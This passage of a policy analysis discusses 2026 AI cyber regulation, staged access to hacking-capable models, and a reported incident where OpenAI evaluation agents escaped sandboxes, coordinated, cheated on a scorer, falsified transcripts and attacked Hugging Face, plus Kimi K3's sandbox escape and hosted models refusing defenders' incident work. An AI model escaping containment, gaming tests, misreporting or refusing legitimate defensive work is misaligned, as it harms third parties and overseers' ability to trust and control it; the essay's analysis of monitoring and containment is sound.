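Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour Amazon found, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But it admits the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so she was right about the drawback.

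The classifier adds little safety against flaws like the ones in the report. When it blocks a request to Fable, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A user who tries Amazon's technique may therefore get a similar answer from Opus 4.8.

The other concessions may matter more. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

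Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for how severe jailbreaks are. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score fairly low on the third as well, since turning its output into test scripts took several manual steps, according to Moussouris. It would score high only on the last, because many people might think of asking a model to fix some code. Such a scale would at least give officials and developers the same questions to argue about before anyone shut a model down.

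The order also affected companies that never received it. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". By early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to officials every day.

### The comparison with PGP

In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a warning on the back that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the United States. Moussouris suggested a new version with "fix this code" on the front. In both the 1990s and 2026, officials treated a tool for self-protection as a weapon, and critics replied that foreigners already had equivalents.

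The comparison with PGP fails on enforcement. By the time prosecutors began to investigate Phil Zimmermann, PGP had already spread overseas, and no order to him could have stopped anyone's copy from working. The Commerce Department needed only one company to comply with its order, and the company did so the same evening.

Tech Policy Press suggested that access to a cloud service may be even harder to regulate than software. The events of June support that only for rules that restrict some customers and not others. Anthropic could switch its models off for everyone, but it could not tell a French customer from an American one. A company that checked its customers' identities could have obeyed the order as written and kept the models available to Americans.

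The order was also easy to reverse, and a mistake undone in 18 days does less damage than one that leaves weak ciphers in web servers for 15 years. But easy reversal also tempts governments to act on thin evidence, and customers remember that it can happen again. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this release and two others as responses to Washington. Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so the order influenced at most the release's timing and advertising. Still, a foreign bank choosing a supplier that week had a good reason to prefer an open-weight model, because it could keep its own copy.

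### Staged access as a middle course

Staged access gives defenders a dangerous tool first, which is nearly the reverse of what the slogan predicts, provided that the right people get in. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted security teams. The new one has three tiers, which the broadcaster CNA describes in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*:

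| Tier | What members may do | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Respond to attacks and analyse malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers who have reported flaws before |
| Red Team | Also break into systems with the owner's permission | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including Glasswing's existing members |

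Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that people outside the programme can still use the public models to check and repair their own code. A newcomer with no record of reporting flaws may not get into the first tier, and a penetration tester who works alone can't join the second. Foreign organisations that want to join the third need approval from the government that had just cut them off.

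OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. It planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak.

Not every defender needs to be a member of Glasswing. If a browser company uses Mythos to repair its product, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals that aren't members. A gun in one house gives the neighbours much less protection. So it made sense to begin with companies whose software runs on millions of machines.

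Each new member also gives attackers another way in. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting a bad actor use its access in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 11% with 12 members and about 87% with 200. If the model is hosted, the developer can end a leak by closing the member's account, but only once it notices something wrong.

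### What Glasswing's members found and repaired

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. By the end of July, the partners' count was at least 129,000. That figure came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws in these two counts were rated high or critical.

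Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws. The rate is lower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Only 217 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November were marked as fixed, according to a count from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Poireault cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded 15 more fixes. VulnCheck's chief executive had signed the June letter, so the company is unlikely to oppose giving defenders these models.

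Some of the findings are also wrong or less serious than they look. By May, outside firms had checked 1,900 of Anthropic's first 23,019 candidate findings and confirmed about 91% of those checked, but Anthropic may have sent the firms the most promising ones. Mythos rated eight of the first 27 catalogued flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating after review. In one case, the model missed that an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

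These numbers weaken the claim that an 18-day interruption did serious damage, because defenders already knew of far more flaws than they could repair. In a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, 37% said finding more flaws than they could fix was the biggest obstacle to securing the software they rely on. Only 11% planned to direct their next spending to more scanning. They lacked people to check reports and write repairs. An AI model can help with some of that work, which is a good argument for letting it answer requests to fix code.

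### Whether open models caught up

Moussouris also predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". Kimi K2.7 had already matched them on the tasks in Amazon's report.

By December, the forecast was plausible but unproven for the hacking skills that set Mythos apart. The British institute's estimate of the lag implied that open models would match Mythos 5 between October and January. But an average lag doesn't show that any particular model had caught up, and by December Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba had all become more cautious about what they published.

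In October, people in the industry spoke of "Black October" after a run of critical flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the most likely explanation was that more people were working to find and patch flaws, and saw reports of overworked response teams as a sign that the system was working. VulnCheck had found attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it credited to Anthropic.

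## Harm from a lawful developer's own systems: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

OpenAI's own systems did the harm, and Hugging Face's security staff were the defenders. OpenAI is the sort of company that would obey a law on AI, so this case has no bad actor of the kind the slogan warns about.

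### What the agents did

The test consisted of 898 problems built from real software flaws, and the models had to write a working attack for each, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left off safeguards that it applies to the versions its customers use. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without open access to the internet.

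METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the help of a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives these dates:

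| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team starts looking into an outage that agents had caused; the hacking tests later resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
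| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. The agents still gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. One Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents ran destructive commands to the company's cloud service only as simulations.

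METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both companies had at first thought the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

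METR's explanation is more convincing than the original one, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. It also fits OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some of those tasks were probably impossible. A few agents called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part.

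METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI to read most of the agents' very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though METR says any removals important to its conclusions are marked in the text.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's because Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's agents found their own way out.

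### Rules for the company that causes the harm

A rule does nothing to stop a fraudster who ignores it, but the slogan leaves out the harm from lawful developers' accidents. A rule on how developers test their own models applies to the companies whose systems cause these accidents, so the more faithfully they obey it, the less harm there is.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a lot. When OpenAI later repeated the test on a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That second claim is somewhat flattering to OpenAI, because it had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the attack. But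 it already monitored most of its internal coding agents before July, so it knew how to take this precaution and had not applied it to these tests.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says the new controls have cost it money and delayed its research. A law requiring such controls could stop less careful rivals from gaining an advantage, as compulsory screening would among DNA suppliers.

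A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when a model's activity in one of its hacking tests reached GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The institute stresses that the model did not escape, since the testers had allowed internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards, as they usually did. If governments require more tests of dangerous skills, they also need to require better containment, or they may cause more such accidents.

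Checks that begin when a company is ready to release a model can also come too late. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the attack took place inside a private research environment before any official review would have started. The American reviews were voluntary.

Audits could cover research environments too. Illinois passed an audit law for AI developers in 2026. At OpenAI, the team that saw the improvised messages in late May understood something that the leaders handling the July outage did not. An auditor might have discovered that an employee's warning could fail to reach the people responsible for security. After an accident, investigators need more access than an ordinary auditor. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data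 for similar behaviour.

Compulsory incident reporting would help victims and other developers, but it depends on monitoring, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. OpenAI didn't identify its agents' role until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The wording of such a rule also matters. On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a large developer to slow or shut down its most powerful models. Developers would have to report serious events, including a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so this attack might have been reportable. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*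 notes that the bill only covers events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

Existing criminal law is a poor substitute for these rules. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988. A jury convicted Robert Morris, the graduate student who released the worm. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter other people's computers, not that he meant to damage them. OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to stay in their sandboxes, so prosecutors would probably find it harder to convict the company. A legal duty to contain and monitor agents would apply whatever the company intended.

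### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, the attack looked like strong evidence for the slogan. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that attackers "obviously don’t respect any guardrails" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, who had defended the June order on Anthropic's models, complained that guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do.

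According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried hosted frontier models before turning to a Chinese model, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. The requests contained logs full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a technology executive wrongly attributed the choice to a lack of access to sufficiently capable closed models.

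The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. With its help they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, put them in order, worked out which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own servers, the analysis didn't send the stolen passwords and keys outside the company.

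The refusals hindered defenders, but it is hard to say how much. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with another AI system that sorts security alerts. In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not claim that the refusals let the agents do more damage, and it quickly found a substitute.

Anthropic's safety filters, not a law, directly caused the refusals. The stricter filter that Anthropic had added to Fable to satisfy officials may have contributed, but Opus refused too.

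A rule requiring OpenAI to contain and monitor its agents could have prevented the attack without taking any tool from Hugging Face. A ban on Chinese models would have taken away GLM-5.2 without stopping the attack, since OpenAI's model, as Chatham House notes, ran on American chips in an American data centre. The case therefore supports the slogan as an objection to banning open-weight models but contradicts it as an objection to containment rules.

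Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model and set it up on their own servers before an attack. This is sensible for a company with the servers and staff to do so, but a small hospital may have neither. Staged access is another solution, but OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders only after the attack. Delangue preferred open models because his staff could use them "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on such models, but not needing permission is an obvious advantage during an attack.

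### Accidents beyond the rule's reach

A law that binds OpenAI does not bind Moonshot, a developer in Beijing. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox and reached the internet. Frontier ran the test independently, using free sandbox software from Britain's AI Security Institute, although news reports linked the test to the institute, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The institute had done its own assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills with the American government's testing centre.

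*Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 exploited loopholes in the sandbox. It did not try to break into another organisation. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier's founder, Yaron Singer, nevertheless thought its lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". One such test doesn't show how often an escape like this would happen or whether it would lead to an attack, but it is good evidence that the problem is not limited to American models.

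The test also shows that who can be regulated doesn't depend only on the developer's nationality. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K3, but Frontier, an American company, was running it when it escaped. Whoever runs an open-weight model has to contain it, so an American containment rule could cover Frontier but not Moonshot. It would not cover people who run the same model in a country without such a rule.

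Some of those countries may adopt their own rules. According to Ding and Anderson, China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. They also write that Z.ai reviewed the security of its next model, GLM-5.3, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Neither measure is evidence that Chinese developers contain their internal tests well.

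Partial coverage is less of a problem for accidents than for crime. A criminal who loses one supplier looks for another, but preventing an accident at OpenAI doesn't cause one at another company. As a hypothetical example, if a rule covers developers who cause 70% of the harm from accidents and halves that harm, the total falls by 35% even if other developers change nothing. The rule would increase total harm only if the harm from accidents elsewhere more than doubled.

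Such harms could increase if the rule drove risky research abroad or slowed careful developers so much that careless ones overtook them. This is the race argument again, and it is a weak objection to requiring developers to monitor agents during tests.

The share of accidents that a rule on leading developers can prevent will probably shrink. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model and agents that used exceptional amounts of computing power, which few organisations could have supplied in July. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. More people will then be able to cause such an accident, and many of them will have no security team watching their agents.
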